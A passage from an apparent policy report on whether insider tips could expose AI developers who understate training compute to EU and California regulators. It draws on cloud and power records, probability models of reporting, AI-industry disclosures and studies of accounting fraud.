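A finance analyst could still notice a discrepancy. Baker and colleagues suggest checking whether a company's claimed activities make sense given its goals, and give the example of a major AI company that claims to spend $1 billion of compute on weather simulations. If the invented developer recorded the 87 days as the cost of answering customers' requests, an analyst might wonder why that cost had risen by $83 million while usage and revenue had not. The analyst would have good reason to ask questions, but hardly enough evidence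 to accuse the company of misreporting.

Some cost figures are calculated from the reported chip-hours, so they cannot independently confirm them. The €500,000 cost in *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a new language model, is 250,000 chip-hours multiplied by an assumed price of €2 per chip-hour. If the hours were wrong, the cost would be wrong in the same proportion. An invoice from another company does not depend on the reported hours in this way.

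### The staff who prepare the figure

Whoever prepares the declaration knows the figure but has to rely on other teams for the inputs. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pretraining, defines a full disclosure as one that includes the compute used in all stages of training, the method of estimating it, the type and number of chips, the chip-hours, the duration and the organisation that supplied the hardware. Researchers, operators and procurement staff each hold part of this information.

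A breakdown by stage makes an omission easier to notice than a single total does. *EngGPT2* lists about 235,000 chip-hours for pretraining, 12,000 for an intermediate stage, 2,000 for training on long texts and 4,000 for fine-tuning and related work. The developers converted each stage to FLOP and added the results to get 5.7 × 10^22. Anyone who had worked on the long-text training could check whether the list included it. Under the standard in *What Carries Forward?*, a developer would give a total to only one significant figure. The invented developer's true total of 1.4 × 10^26 would then appear as 1 × 10^26, which doesn't show whether the model is above California's threshold.

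In the invented company, a compliance analyst might receive only the first phase's records and correctly calculate the declared figure of 8 × 10^25 from them, without knowing that a second phase existed. The researchers would know about the second phase but not the declared figure. But collecting the inputs can also create witnesses. If the analyst asks a training lead for the first phase's token count, the lead may wonder why she did not ask for the second's. The analyst herself would learn that there was another phase if a manager told her to use only the first.

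### Cloud, data-centre and power suppliers

A developer that rents its chips leaves records with the cloud provider. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which draws on interviews with six commercial cloud providers, describes these records. For billing, providers record which hardware a customer requests and for how many hours, and the customer can hardly alter this information. They also monitor power use and network traffic, and some record the activity of individual chips. They do not normally look at a customer's code, data or model. An employee of the provider could confirm that the invented developer had 20,000 chips for 87 days, but could not name the model or give its size.

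A cluster operator might be able to tell that a job was training. Large runs tend to use many chips at a steady rate, with regular patterns of communication between them and little internet traffic. In research, programs that classify computing jobs from signs like these have reached 95% accuracy, but the tests covered a small range of systems and fairly uniform jobs. Even a 5% error rate may be too high when a false alarm means reporting a customer to a regulator.

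Power companies know less, because the omitted phase's draw of about 26 MW would show them that the building was busy but not why. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) argue in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* that an independent meter at the facility could indicate training, because chips in training alternate about once a second between intense calculation and a lower-power exchange of results. Their evidence comes from simulated power data, and other loads with a similar rhythm could produce the same signal. The meter would also have to take at least two readings a second, so an electricity bill, which totals consumption over far longer periods, cannot show the pattern.

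### Why confidential declarations widen the gap

The invented developer repeated its figure in public, so its employees can compare it with what they know. A researcher who worked on both phases can easily see that the figure is false, because the parameters and tokens give 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP and the company announced 8 × 10^25. A cluster operator's logs show about 97 million chip-hours for the two phases together, which corresponds to 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation or 8 × 10^25 at 23%. Both rates are within the normal range, so she cannot tell that the figure is false unless she knows the true utilisation.

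If the figure goes only to the AI Office, even the best-informed researcher cannot compare it with what she saw. She knows that the second phase took place, but probably assumes that the legal department counted it. Employees are therefore least able to spot a false figure when declarations are confidential. An authority can also infer less from their silence, because several hundred engineers might be willing to report a false figure but say nothing because none of them knows that it is false.

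California doesn't require companies to report a compute figure that an engineer could check, but an engineer who knows that a model took more than 10^26 FLOP to train can look for the transparency report that should accompany its release. She would have to know the law and add up the compute used in pretraining and post-training. A missing report may only mean that the company has not released the model yet.

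Two witnesses who know different things can together prove what neither could alone. The strongest pair is a researcher who worked on the second phase and the analyst who prepared the declared figure. The researcher can establish that the second phase took place and trained this model, and the analyst can establish that the declaration covers only the first phase. If a cluster operator replaced the researcher, the pair could prove that the declaration leaves out 87 days of chip use, but not that the chips were training the model. A finance officer and a power company employee would add little to each other's accounts, since both know only that the cluster was expensive and busy. Two engineers from the same team would also mostly repeat each other.

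An authority can combine tips from witnesses who don't know each other, or use one tip to decide whom to interview next. The AI Office already has the declaration, so a single researcher may be enough there. One may also be enough under a programme that lets staff read the relevant parts of the declaration, as Baker and colleagues propose. Officials in California have no declared figure, so they would want a second witness from among the managers and lawyers who decided that the model was below the threshold.

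### Clear omissions and disputed counts

An entire undeclared training run is the easiest violation to recognise and check. Everyone on the team can name the model and say when it was trained, and an official only has to see whether any declaration mentions it. An omitted training phase is nearly as easy if the checkpoints connect it to a declared model. A wrong input to the compute calculation, such as utilisation or token count, is harder because few people know the true figure.

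Disputes over what counts are the hardest, because a project normally uses far more compute than its final training runs do. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that developing a family of language models took about 13.2 million chip-hours, of which the final runs took about 1.49 million. The team also used about 4.9 million hours on a different type of chip to generate synthetic training data, and lists them separately because the two chips' hours are not comparable. The Swiss project described in *Apertus 1.5* (2026) was allocated 9 million chip-hours, and the logged segments of its main training add up to about 2 million. That total excludes fine-tuning, evaluation, experiments and some phases missing from the log.

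An operator who mistook the project's total compute for the final model's would overstate the figure about ninefold in the former case and four or five times in the latter, so an honest tip could be wrong by that much. The correct figure would lie between the final model's compute and the project's total, because the European Commission excludes failed experiments but includes the generation of private synthetic data. Finding it would require knowing the purpose and outcome of each large job, which a scheduler's log doesn't normally contain. An insider who can describe what the chips did often can't judge whether that work counts under the law.

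### How an authority could check a tip

Suppose the AI Office receives a tip that names the model, the cluster and the months of the second phase. It could start with the developer's declaration and technical documentation, including the assumptions behind the declared figure. It could then request the scheduler's log for those months, the training configurations, the monitoring data and a dated list of checkpoints that shows which earlier checkpoint each run started from. The checkpoints deserve priority because they can show whether the finished model was built on the second phase. If it was not, the second phase, however many chips it used, may have been a failed experiment that the developer was entitled to leave out of its declared figure.

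Companies do not keep all their records, so an early request is more likely to succeed. Lablup had detailed measurements for only 55 days of a campaign that lasted months. Konishi and colleagues had to take the times of equipment faults from staff chat messages, which were too imprecise for reliable statistics.

The log records chip-hours, which the AI Office must convert to FLOP. Each chip in the example has a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, so 41.7 million chip-hours amount to at most 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Multiplying this maximum by the utilisation gives the estimate.

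| Utilisation in the omitted phase | Compute of the omitted phase | Total, with the declared 8 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 40% | 6 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 60% | 9 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP |

Utilisation above about 13% takes the total over California's threshold, and utilisation above 16% puts the declared figure outside the European Commission's 30% margin. Both values are below the normal range, so the exact utilisation hardly matters here. If the declared figure for the first phase is accurate, a tip with only the number of chips and the dates can show that the developer crossed California's threshold.

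The developer might answer that its chips ran at 23% utilisation throughout, so that both phases together used 8 × 10^25 FLOP. The documentation could refute this, because 8 × 10^25 FLOP over the first phase's 56 million chip-hours implies a utilisation of 40%. The formula based on the model provides a second test, since it does not depend on utilisation. The AI Office would also have to check the number format, because a utilisation figure is meaningless unless it refers to the same peak speed as the rest of the calculation. An H100's peak speed is about twice as high with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and the Solar Open team used a mixture of both.

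Honest records of the same training run can differ widely. *Apertus* (2025), the report on the earlier Swiss models, puts the compute of its largest model at 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP and the main run at around 6 million chip-hours. With a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, that implies a utilisation of about 31%. But the 6 million chip-hours exclude failures, downtime and model loading time. With these overheads, a realistic run would take 4,096 chips about 90 days, or 8.8 million chip-hours, which lowers the implied utilisation to 21%. An official who applied the 31% utilisation to the 8.8 million chip-hours would overestimate the compute by almost half, more than the Commission's margin allows.

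Smaller discrepancies are also common. *EngGPT2* lists 2,000 chip-hours for the training stage with long texts, but that stage took about 20 hours on up to 512 chips, which could be as much as 10,000 chip-hours. Perhaps most of the chips were used only briefly. An official would have to ask about such a gap before treating it as a sign of concealment.

Comparing similar models is a rougher test. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) divides Meta's reported token counts by its reported chip-hours and gets 8 to 9 million tokens per chip-hour for both Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. If a developer declared a run far from its usual rate, the AI Office could ask why. There might be an innocent explanation, since token counts are approximate and utilisation varies between phases.

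All these calculations use the developer's own records, so the AI Office would want at least one source that the developer does not control. If the developer rented its chips, the cloud provider's bills can confirm how many it rented and when, and providers already hand over records when a government makes an enforceable request. The bills give an upper limit on the number of chips in use, because a customer may pay for chips that it has reserved but is not using. If the developer owns the cluster, electricity data may be the best outside source.

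Electricity data can refute a tip more easily than confirm it. If the utility's meter shows the site drew little power during the 87 days, the chips were mostly idle and the whistleblower was wrong. If it shows the expected 26 MW, the developer can't claim the chips were idle but can still claim they were serving customers. More detailed measurements have a similar limit. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives only an upper bound on the undeclared compute consistent with a record of power use.

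Energy readings can help check a scheduler's log only if they come from an actual meter. Both Apertus reports estimate energy by multiplying chip-hours by an assumed 560 watts per chip module. This is a reasonable way to describe a model's footprint, but an estimate based on the log's chip-hours would match the log even if the log were false.

If outside bills or meter readings support the chip-hour figure, and the checkpoints connect those hours to the declared model, the case no longer depends on the whistleblower's word. If the records show that the chips were serving customers or running an abandoned experiment, she was mistaken, perhaps in good faith. The hardest case to resolve would be a busy cluster with no surviving checkpoints or configurations, because the authority would have to ask the people who were there what the 42 million chip-hours were used for.

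## Whether those who know would speak

An employee who recognises a concealed run still has to decide whether to report it. With n people who recognise the violation, and a probability q that each of them independently reports it within a year, the earlier formula for at least one report becomes

1 − (1 − q)^n

If each person who knows has an independent probability q of speaking up, and q is 0.5%, the chance that at least one does is about 10% when 20 people know and 78% when 300 do. Other values of q give very different answers.

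| Chance that each person reports within a year | At least one report, 20 people know | At least one report, 300 people know |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 3% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 26% |
| 0.5% | 10% | 78% |
| 2% | 33% | 99.8% |

The 0.5% is only an illustration, because nobody has measured q for AI companies. To measure it, a researcher would have to count the people who recognised a violation and said nothing, and such people rarely leave a record.

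The probability of a report also grows with time, because people who change jobs still know what they saw. At q = 0.5%, a group of 20 has about a 39% chance of producing a report within five years. But even a group of 300 has only a 30% chance of producing one within 87 days, the length of the phase that the invented developer omitted. An authority that relies on tips is therefore more likely to learn of a run after it has ended than while it is under way.

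### Loyalty and fear that colleagues share

People who work together don't decide independently whether to report. Suppose a company is equally likely to be one where each person has a 1% chance of reporting or one where nobody would ever report. The average chance per person is 0.5%, but the probability of at least one report is lower than if each person independently had a 0.5% chance. With 20 people who know, it is 9% instead of 10%. With 300, it is 48% instead of 78%, and no number of extra witnesses can raise it above 50%, because they make no difference at a company where nobody would report.

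Money is one reason colleagues might all stay silent. In mid-2025, OpenAI's leaders were considering an ownership structure that would give employees about a third of the company, according to *INSIDE AI #16* (2025), a newsletter from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders at AI companies. Under that structure, a scandal over a false compute declaration could cost all those employees money.

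Colleagues can also embolden one another to report. This would make a first report more likely if they shared their doubts before anyone had gone outside the company. Encouragement that came only after a first report would still give the authority more witnesses.

### What other exposed secrets suggest

A much-publicised estimate of how often people give secrets away comes from Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*. Grimes wanted to test whether claims such as a faked Moon landing could be true, given how many people would have had to keep quiet. He took three real secrets that came out and assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by then. If N people kept a secret for t years, the annual probability p that any one of them gives it away is then at least

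p = 1 − (1 − ln 2 ÷ t)^(1/N)

| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Annual rate per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0004% |
| The Tuskegee study, which withheld penicillin from men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0004% |
| Unsound forensic evidence from the FBI's laboratory | 500 | 6 | 0.02% |

Grimes used the lowest rate, about 4 × 10^-6, to give the supposed conspirators the benefit of the doubt. At that rate, if 300 people knew about a concealed run, the chance of at least one report would be about 0.1% a year. The FBI rate, which is 60 times higher, would raise that chance to about 7%.

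Both results depend heavily on whom Grimes counted. For PRISM he used the agency's entire staff, although he accepted that far fewer people probably knew about the programme. For the FBI he used a modern estimate of all forensic staff, 500, although only 28 agents did the hair analysis at the centre of the scandal. Using 28 instead raises the annual rate to 0.44% and the chance that at least one of 300 people reports from 7% to 73%, so the FBI case can be used to argue either that insiders would speak or that they would stay silent.

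Counting whole staffs makes the rate too low, but choosing only secrets that came out makes it too high. Hagen (2022) raises this second problem with Grimes's method in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* Nobody knows how many other secrets people have kept, so three exposed cases cannot show how long a typical secret lasts. Grimes concedes that his choice of cases might bias his estimate upwards but thinks his generous headcounts more than make up for it. He cannot check this, so even his lowest rate is not a reliable minimum.

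Hagen also reports an objection by the philosopher M Dentith that the people who exposed these secrets had not taken part in the wrongdoing. Frederic Whitehurst, for example, had no part in the FBI laboratory misconduct he revealed. Hagen replies that they did at least work inside those institutions. This is encouraging for training compute, since an authority would also depend on people who came across a false figure without having agreed to hide it. But it means that n should count everyone in a position to find out, and Hagen considers that number too vague to measure.

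Grimes's own cases suggest that a single leak does not always expose a secret, although he assumes it does. Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors over about five years before the scandal became public. In the Tuskegee case, the researchers had published their work in medical journals, and Peter Buxtun went to the press only after managers had dismissed his concerns. The probability that someone reports a secret is therefore higher than the probability that anyone acts on the report.

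The model has mathematical faults too. Its expected number of leaks can never exceed one a year, so even a secret shared by millions would have only a 63% chance of coming out in the first year. The original equations were also wrong for groups that change in size. When readers pointed this out, the journal's handling editor said the conclusions should not change. One of those readers, mjrobbins (2016), answered that the conclusions held only because Grimes had tested the model on too narrow a set of cases. Grimes (2016) later fixed the error in *Correction* and said his conclusions, which assume a constant group size, were unaffected. The error matters for AI companies, where staff come and go, because the original equations allowed the chance of exposure to fall as people left the group. Under the corrected equations, it never falls.

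Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, applies the same lowest rate to a new subject, so the paper does not independently confirm it. Ross, in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, adds that arguments of this kind cannot rule out a small conspiracy that never needs new members. A few executives and lawyers who agree on a false compute figure could form such a conspiracy if nobody else has to help them defend it.

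### How many people would know

Contributor lists give a rough initial estimate of n. Baker and colleagues counted everyone credited on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini, and also counted just the "core contributors" each developer named. The percentages below are calculated for both counts using the illustrative q of 0.5%.

| Model | Core contributors | At least one report within a year | All listed contributors | At least one report within a year |
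|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85 | 35% | 287 | 76% |
| Llama 3 | 222 | 67% | 529 | 93% |
| Gemini | 712 | 97% | 1,254 | 99.8% |

These percentages would be right only if everyone on the list recognised the violation and nobody else did. Many contributors prepare data, test the model's behaviour or write software around it, and may never learn how long the chips ran. Even fewer would see a confidential declaration. The true n might be a few dozen for a false declaration to the AI Office, and under ten for a developer in California that privately decides its model is below the threshold.

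The lists also leave out many people inside the company, such as product staff. According to press reports that AIWI summarises, the team behind Meta's Llama models had nearly 2,000 members in 2025, almost four times the number credited on Llama 3. Most of them probably knew little about any one training run, but some would have heard about it from colleagues. Former employees should be counted too.

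### Smaller teams and automated research

A developer that wants to keep a secret can limit who learns of it. Hagen cites Fletcher Prouty, the liaison between the US military and the CIA in the early 1960s, who described how planners divided up secret operations so that no single leak would reveal much. AI companies have not always worked this way. Calvin French-Owen, who left OpenAI in 2025, wrote that practically all its communication was on Slack and that employees started projects without asking much permission. Several teams built prototypes of the same coding product, Codex, before its launch. In a company like that, news of a large training run would spread easily.

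French-Owen also reports that only about 17 people took Codex from the first lines of code to a public launch in seven weeks, and that their work included fine-tuning a model. Training a model on 20,000 chips is a far larger job, but a company that gives a small team this much freedom could also give it a confidential project.

Reducing the number of people who know (n) may also reduce each person's chance of reporting (q). If a fact appears in a newspaper, the company can identify the source much more easily among 20 people who knew it than among 300. Suppose that cutting the group from 300 to 20 also lowers each person's chance of reporting from 0.5% to 0.1%. The probability of at least one report then falls from 78% to 2%. If each person's chance had stayed at 0.5%, it would have fallen only to 10%. An insider in a small group would be safer reporting something that many people know, such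 as which months the cluster was busy, than quoting a document that only a few have read.

Companies may also need fewer researchers as AI systems take over more of the work. Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown told investors in a 2026 presentation that progress in training efficiency could accelerate as its model Claude finds improvements by itself, according to Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida* (2026). Anthropic measures these improvements as compute multipliers. A multiplier of 4 means it can train the same model with a quarter of the compute.

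A fourfold multiplier would shorten the hypothetical developer's omitted phase from 87 days to about 22, leaving less time for people to notice it. In California, it might also remove the reason to hide the phase, because the total would drop from 1.4 × 10^26 to 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, well below the state's threshold. The total would still exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25. However, Brown was trying to sell shares, and his statement doesn't show how many people a future training run will need.

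Baker and colleagues accept that automation could make whistleblowing less effective, but they expect that even if AI systems do all the engineering, people will still lead the company, build and maintain the data centres, and oversee the AI systems' work. This is a good answer for a hidden data centre but a weaker one for a false compute figure. Maintenance workers know that the chips were busy but not which model they were training, and the leaders who know the figure may have chosen to falsify it. The researchers and engineers who can link the chips' activity to a particular model are the people automation would replace. Detection would then largely depend on whether the remaining overseers saw enough of the work to make that link themselves.

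Baker and colleagues suggest that developers could be required to train automated engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A developer could remove this behaviour or never build it in, but the people who did so would become potential whistleblowers.

### What insiders at AI companies have disclosed

AI company insiders do speak, increasingly without giving their names. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* selects 30 cases of anonymous disclosure from March 2025 to February 2026. Sixteen concerned AI safety, which AIWI interprets broadly to include child abuse material, military contracts, rushed safety tests and the conduct of executives. None of the sixteen concerned a false training-compute figure.

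These cases suggest that Grimes's lowest rate is far too low for AI companies, at least on subjects that upset people. At 4 × 10^-6 per person a year, 16 disclosures in one year would require about four million people who knew the information. But the cases don't provide a better value for q, because nobody knows how many others saw the same things and stayed silent. Some of the sources, including Pentagon officials and federal workers, didn't work for AI companies and faced different risks.

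Most of these disclosures reached the public through journalists, so they were leaks rather than tips to an authority. Some still led to official action. After Reuters published an internal Meta policy that allowed chatbots to hold "sensual" conversations with children, 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies and the Senate opened an investigation. More than 30 current and former workers at xAI described users' requests for child abuse material, and AIWI links their accounts to later criminal investigations in France and Malaysia. A misstated FLOP total would probably prompt fewer workers to speak and fewer officials to respond.

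People who speak publicly have usually tried to raise the matter inside the company first. AIWI found this in all six named cases it documents from AI and other technology companies. The case closest to a concealed training run is Jack Poulson's. He spent about a month asking for explanations inside Google about Dragonfly, a censored search engine the company was secretly building for China. He then resigned and spoke out, which helped end the project.

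Going to a manager first has drawbacks for an authority. The company might correct a false figure before anyone outside hears of it, which would be good, but it might also use the warning to identify the employee and prepare an explanation. In all six of AIWI's cases, the company eventually changed something. These cases are weak evidence of the usual result of speaking up, because AIWI chose them from more than 70, and people whose complaints achieved nothing are less likely to become known.

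Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that employees who object or resign can influence their employers because the companies fear losing talent. If this is right, a developer may be reluctant to tell a large team that it has declared a false figure, even if it expects nobody to report it to an authority. The threat of resignations would then prevent some false declarations without producing any tips.

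### Exit agreements, leak hunts and unknown policies

OpenAI's treatment of departing employees shows how a company can lower q. Until a dispute in 2024, it asked them to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. AIWI reports that Daniel Kokotajlo put about $2 million at risk by refusing, or 85% of his family's wealth at the time. It also cites a post on the forum LessWrong, according to which more than 500 former employees were bound by such agreements and only five of them had publicly confirmed that OpenAI had released them.

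Also in 2024, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements discouraged staff from taking concerns to regulators. Such agreements could keep tips from reaching the authorities, whereas a ban on criticism mostly affects what people say in public.

Kokotajlo and other current and former AI company employees then published the "Right to Warn" letter, which asked companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. AIWI names seven of the signatories, six of whom had already left their companies. The letter and the dispute influenced later legislation, including SB 53, though AIWI acknowledges it cannot trace a direct link.

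The lifetime agreements could have especially reduced an authority's chances of getting a tip, because people who have left a company no longer risk their jobs by speaking. If 100 of the 300 people who know of a concealed run have left, and an agreement silences all of them, the probability of at least one report within a year falls from 78% to 63% at q = 0.5%. The drop is larger if former employees would otherwise have been the most willing to speak.

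Companies also try to identify employees who leak. AIWI describes a case from February 2026 in which OpenAI's security team reportedly gave a custom version of ChatGPT access to internal Slack messages, emails and documents, then fed it news articles to work out which employees had seen the leaked information. This account came from a single anonymous source. Such a search would be harder if an insider described the violation in her own words to an authority that kept her message confidential, because the company would have no published text to compare with its records.

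Some insiders don't know where they could report safely. By late July 2025, OpenAI was the only one of six leading AI companies that had published its internal whistleblowing policy, and it did so under public pressure over its exit agreements. A company can explain its policy to staff without publishing it, but one insider at an AI company told campaigners that they knew little about their employer's procedures and felt uncomfortable asking. Another expected subtle consequences rather than dismissal. No survey shows how common such doubts are.

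Unclear procedures are a particular problem for reports about compute misreporting. An engineer who sees a chatbot produce something harmful knows roughly whom to tell, but one who suspects that a token count is wrong may not know whether to tell the safety team, the lawyers or the finance department. If she asks all three, she makes herself easier to identify.

### Disclosures about training and compute

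In two of AIWI's 16 cases, what insiders saw differed from what the company had announced about its models or computing power. Anonymous Meta engineers raised concerns about Llama 4 after Meta allegedly submitted a specially optimised version to benchmark tests instead of the public one. People involved in Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion infrastructure project, disclosed that it had completed no data-centre deals six months after it was announced. In both cases employees could compare the company's public claim with what they knew, which an engineer cannot do with a confidential figure.

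The allegations about Huawei's Pangu models come closer to misreported training. In 2025, a research group called HonestAGI compared the parameters of Pangu Pro with those of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B and found a correlation of 0.927, whereas similar comparisons rarely exceed 0.7. An anonymous author who claimed to work at Huawei then published a long account on GitHub. The author alleged that one team had repeatedly taken competitors' trained models, first Qwen and then DeepSeek-V3, and presented them as its own work. The author also said that another team struggled to train models from scratch on Huawei's own chips, without what the author considered fair access to computing power. Huawei acknowledged that it had referred to open-source implementations, which it called common practice.

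Resentment may have given the author a reason both to speak and to exaggerate. Part of the account is second-hand, since the author heard from colleagues how the team tried to remove traces of Qwen. HonestAGI's analysis supports the claim of copying for one model but cannot confirm who ordered the copying or what the team intended.

If the allegation is true, Huawei used less compute of its own than it would have needed to train a model from scratch. That is the reverse of the invented developer's omission. But in its guidelines, the European Commission expects a provider to count the compute used to produce any weights it takes from another model, so a declaration covering only Huawei's own compute would be too low. An insider could help correct such a figure by saying where the weights came from, even without knowing how many FLOP either company had used.

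Jacob Coxon's case shows that a person may speak out about AI and still keep compute figures secret. Coxon reportedly resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after about four months and warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. He did not believe he was giving away company secrets, according to iDNES.cz's *Příběh mužem který odešel z Anthropiku, aby svět varoval před AI*. In November he said that a chart in Anthropic's presentation to investors had been a major factor in his decision to leave. The chart shows the company's compute multiplier rising since July 2024, but its vertical axis has no numbers. Coxon said he wished he could discuss the absolute figures but would not break his confidentiality agreement.

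Infobae notes that neither Coxon's employment at Anthropic nor the slide's origin had been officially or independently confirmed. His silence shows that willingness to warn the public is a poor guide to whether someone will reveal a number. It doesn't show that he would have kept quiet about a violation, because nothing in Infobae's report suggests that the chart is false. Even an employee who knew the true values could hardly call the chart false, because its curve has no numbers to contradict.

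Leaks have had more influence on estimates of compute that companies never disclosed. OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's training compute. The usual public estimate, about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, relies heavily on details about the model's size, data and hardware that circulated in 2023 and that OpenAI has not confirmed. If those details came from insiders, they helped outsiders estimate an undisclosed figure but did not show that a reported figure was false.

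Figures from anonymous sources can also differ widely. The Business Times' *The AI boom is threatened by an epidemic of unreliable numbers* recounts that in October 2026 the Financial Times put OpenAI's revenue at nearly $50 billion, a week after Axios had reported $70 billion. The two outlets may have measured different things, but the higher figure is 40% above the lower one, and a gap that large in training compute would exceed the European Commission's allowed margin of error. An authority would learn more from a leaked token count or scheduler log than from a leaked total, because it could check how the source arrived at the number.

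No confirmed case of an insider exposing a false training-compute figure had become public by mid-November 2026, but this is only weak evidence that insiders would stay silent. There may have been no false figure to expose, or nobody outside a small group may have recognised one. AIWI's survey period ended in February 2026, about five months before the AI Office could enforce the EU's rules. If an engineer has sent the office a tip, the public may not hear of it unless the case leads to a penalty.

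## What insider tips have caught in accounting fraud

In accounting fraud, as in compute misreporting, a company publishes or files a false number, and most of the people who know it is false work for the company. Researchers have studied accounting fraud for decades, so there is far more evidence on what insiders reveal than there is yet from the AI industry.

Supporters of whistleblowing often cite a survey of fraud cases that the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, runs every two years. In the latest edition, *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), tips exposed 43% of 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, almost three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so employee tips exposed roughly 24% of all cases. External audits exposed about 2%.

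The 43% is a share of detected frauds only. Each investigator in the survey described the largest case he or she had worked on between January 2024 and September 2025, and ACFE accepted only completed investigations in which the investigator was reasonably sure who was responsible. If two frauds went undetected for each one detected, tips would have exposed 14% of all frauds.

Most of the cases also differ in kind from compute misreporting, because ACFE counts fraud that people commit against the organisation they work for. Theft or misuse of the employer's property occurred in 90% of the cases and corruption in 45%, with some overlap. A false financial statement, the nearest equivalent of a false compute figure, occurred in 6%. Reporting a colleague for stealing helps the employer, whereas reporting a concealed training run means accusing the employer. Among whistleblowers who bypassed the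 formal channels, 32% went first to their direct supervisor, but an engineer's supervisor may have helped to conceal the run.

Frauds by owners and executives lasted a median of 23 months before they were caught, compared with 8 months for those by ordinary employees. Financial statement frauds lasted 24 months. The phase that the invented developer omitted took 87 days.

### Who exposed fraud at large companies

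Corporate fraud against investors is a closer comparison. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales 2009; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010) started from 2,171 US shareholder class actions filed between 1996 and 2004. It kept companies with at least $750 million in assets, removed suits that judges dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million, and had 216 cases left after some further exclusions. Strictly speaking, these are allegations, because the companies settled before any verdict.

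For each case, the researchers read about 800 news articles to find out who first brought the fraud to light. Their answer sometimes differs from the popular one. For Enron, they credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, who is famous as the whistleblower. In 64 cases, the company's own management or board revealed the fraud. The percentages below refer to the other 152, and the last column gives the nearest equivalent for a false compute figure.

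| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases | Nearest equivalent for training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 17% | Engineers, cluster operators, compliance staff |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% | None, unless the false figure affects a share price |
| Financial analysts | about 14% | Researchers who estimate compute from public information |
| Industry regulators | 13% | Officials who inspect data centres for other reasons |
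| Journalists | 13% | Journalists |
| Auditors | 10.5% | None |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 7% | The AI Office |

Employees exposed more frauds than any other group, but only 27 of the full 216 cases, or one in eight. They come across evidence in their ordinary work, while a short seller or lawyer has to look for it. In Dyck and colleagues' statistical model, people without direct access to inside information were 15 percentage points less likely to expose a fraud. That gap was no longer statistically clear when they gave more weight to cases with larger settlements and fines, which also raised the journalists' share to 24%. The study may undercount employees, because some of the journalists and short sellers may have had secret help from one.

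Speaking up damaged many of these employees' careers. In 37% of the 27 cases, the whistleblower hid their identity. (The paper's introduction gives 45%, but its other percentages fit 37%.) Of the 17 whom the press named, 14 said their employer had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. The lawyer for James Bingham, who reported fraud at Xerox, said no large American company would hire Bingham again.

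After the Enron and WorldCom scandals, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects employees who report fraud. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that this protection had any effect. Over the same period, a new professional standard gave auditors more responsibility for finding fraud, and the share of cases that auditors exposed rose from 6% to 24%. The period after the reforms was short and included few cases, so the protection may have needed longer to work. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that banning retaliation would by itself produce many tips about training compute.

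### How much fraud nobody catches

The same economists later used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, to estimate how many frauds stay hidden (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023, *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*). About a fifth of large listed US companies were Andersen clients in 2001. After the Enron scandal broke, new auditors, journalists and short sellers examined those companies unusually closely. The study considered frauds that began before the end of November 2001, so the extra scrutiny could not have deterred them.

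Suppose that Andersen's clients were as likely to commit fraud as other companies, and that the extra scrutiny revealed every fraud among them. The share of frauds that come to light in normal times is then

detection rate = share of other companies with a revealed fraud ÷ share of former Andersen clients with a revealed fraud

If fraud emerged at 1% of other companies and 3% of former Andersen clients, the detection rate would be one third. If the scrutiny missed some frauds, the true share among Andersen's clients would be above 3% and the detection rate would be below one third, so the method gives an upper bound on the detection rate.

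The best estimate of the detection rate was 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%, but the rate depends on what counts as fraud. It was 29% for securities fraud that auditors helped to reveal, 47% for securities fraud in general and 52% for misconduct that led to an SEC accounting enforcement release. The study concludes that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year. These estimates assume that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. Earlier research supports this assumption, because it found that Andersen's clients had corrected their accounts no more often than similar companies with other auditors.

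Together, the two studies suggest that employees expose roughly 4% to 6% of all frauds at large companies, if 33% to 47% of frauds come to light and employees start the process in one of every eight of those. This estimate may be too low if employees secretly helped journalists, or too high because the detection rate is an upper bound.

The result also suggests that the illustrative 0.5% used earlier for q, each person's annual chance of reporting a violation, is optimistic. A 5% chance that an employee exposes a typical fraud implies a chance of about 0.26% per person if 20 people know about it, or about 0.017% if 300 do, and these figures cover the whole time until a fraud comes to light, not just one year. But they include only reports that exposed a fraud, so they leave out employees who spoke up and were ignored.

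### What happens after an allegation

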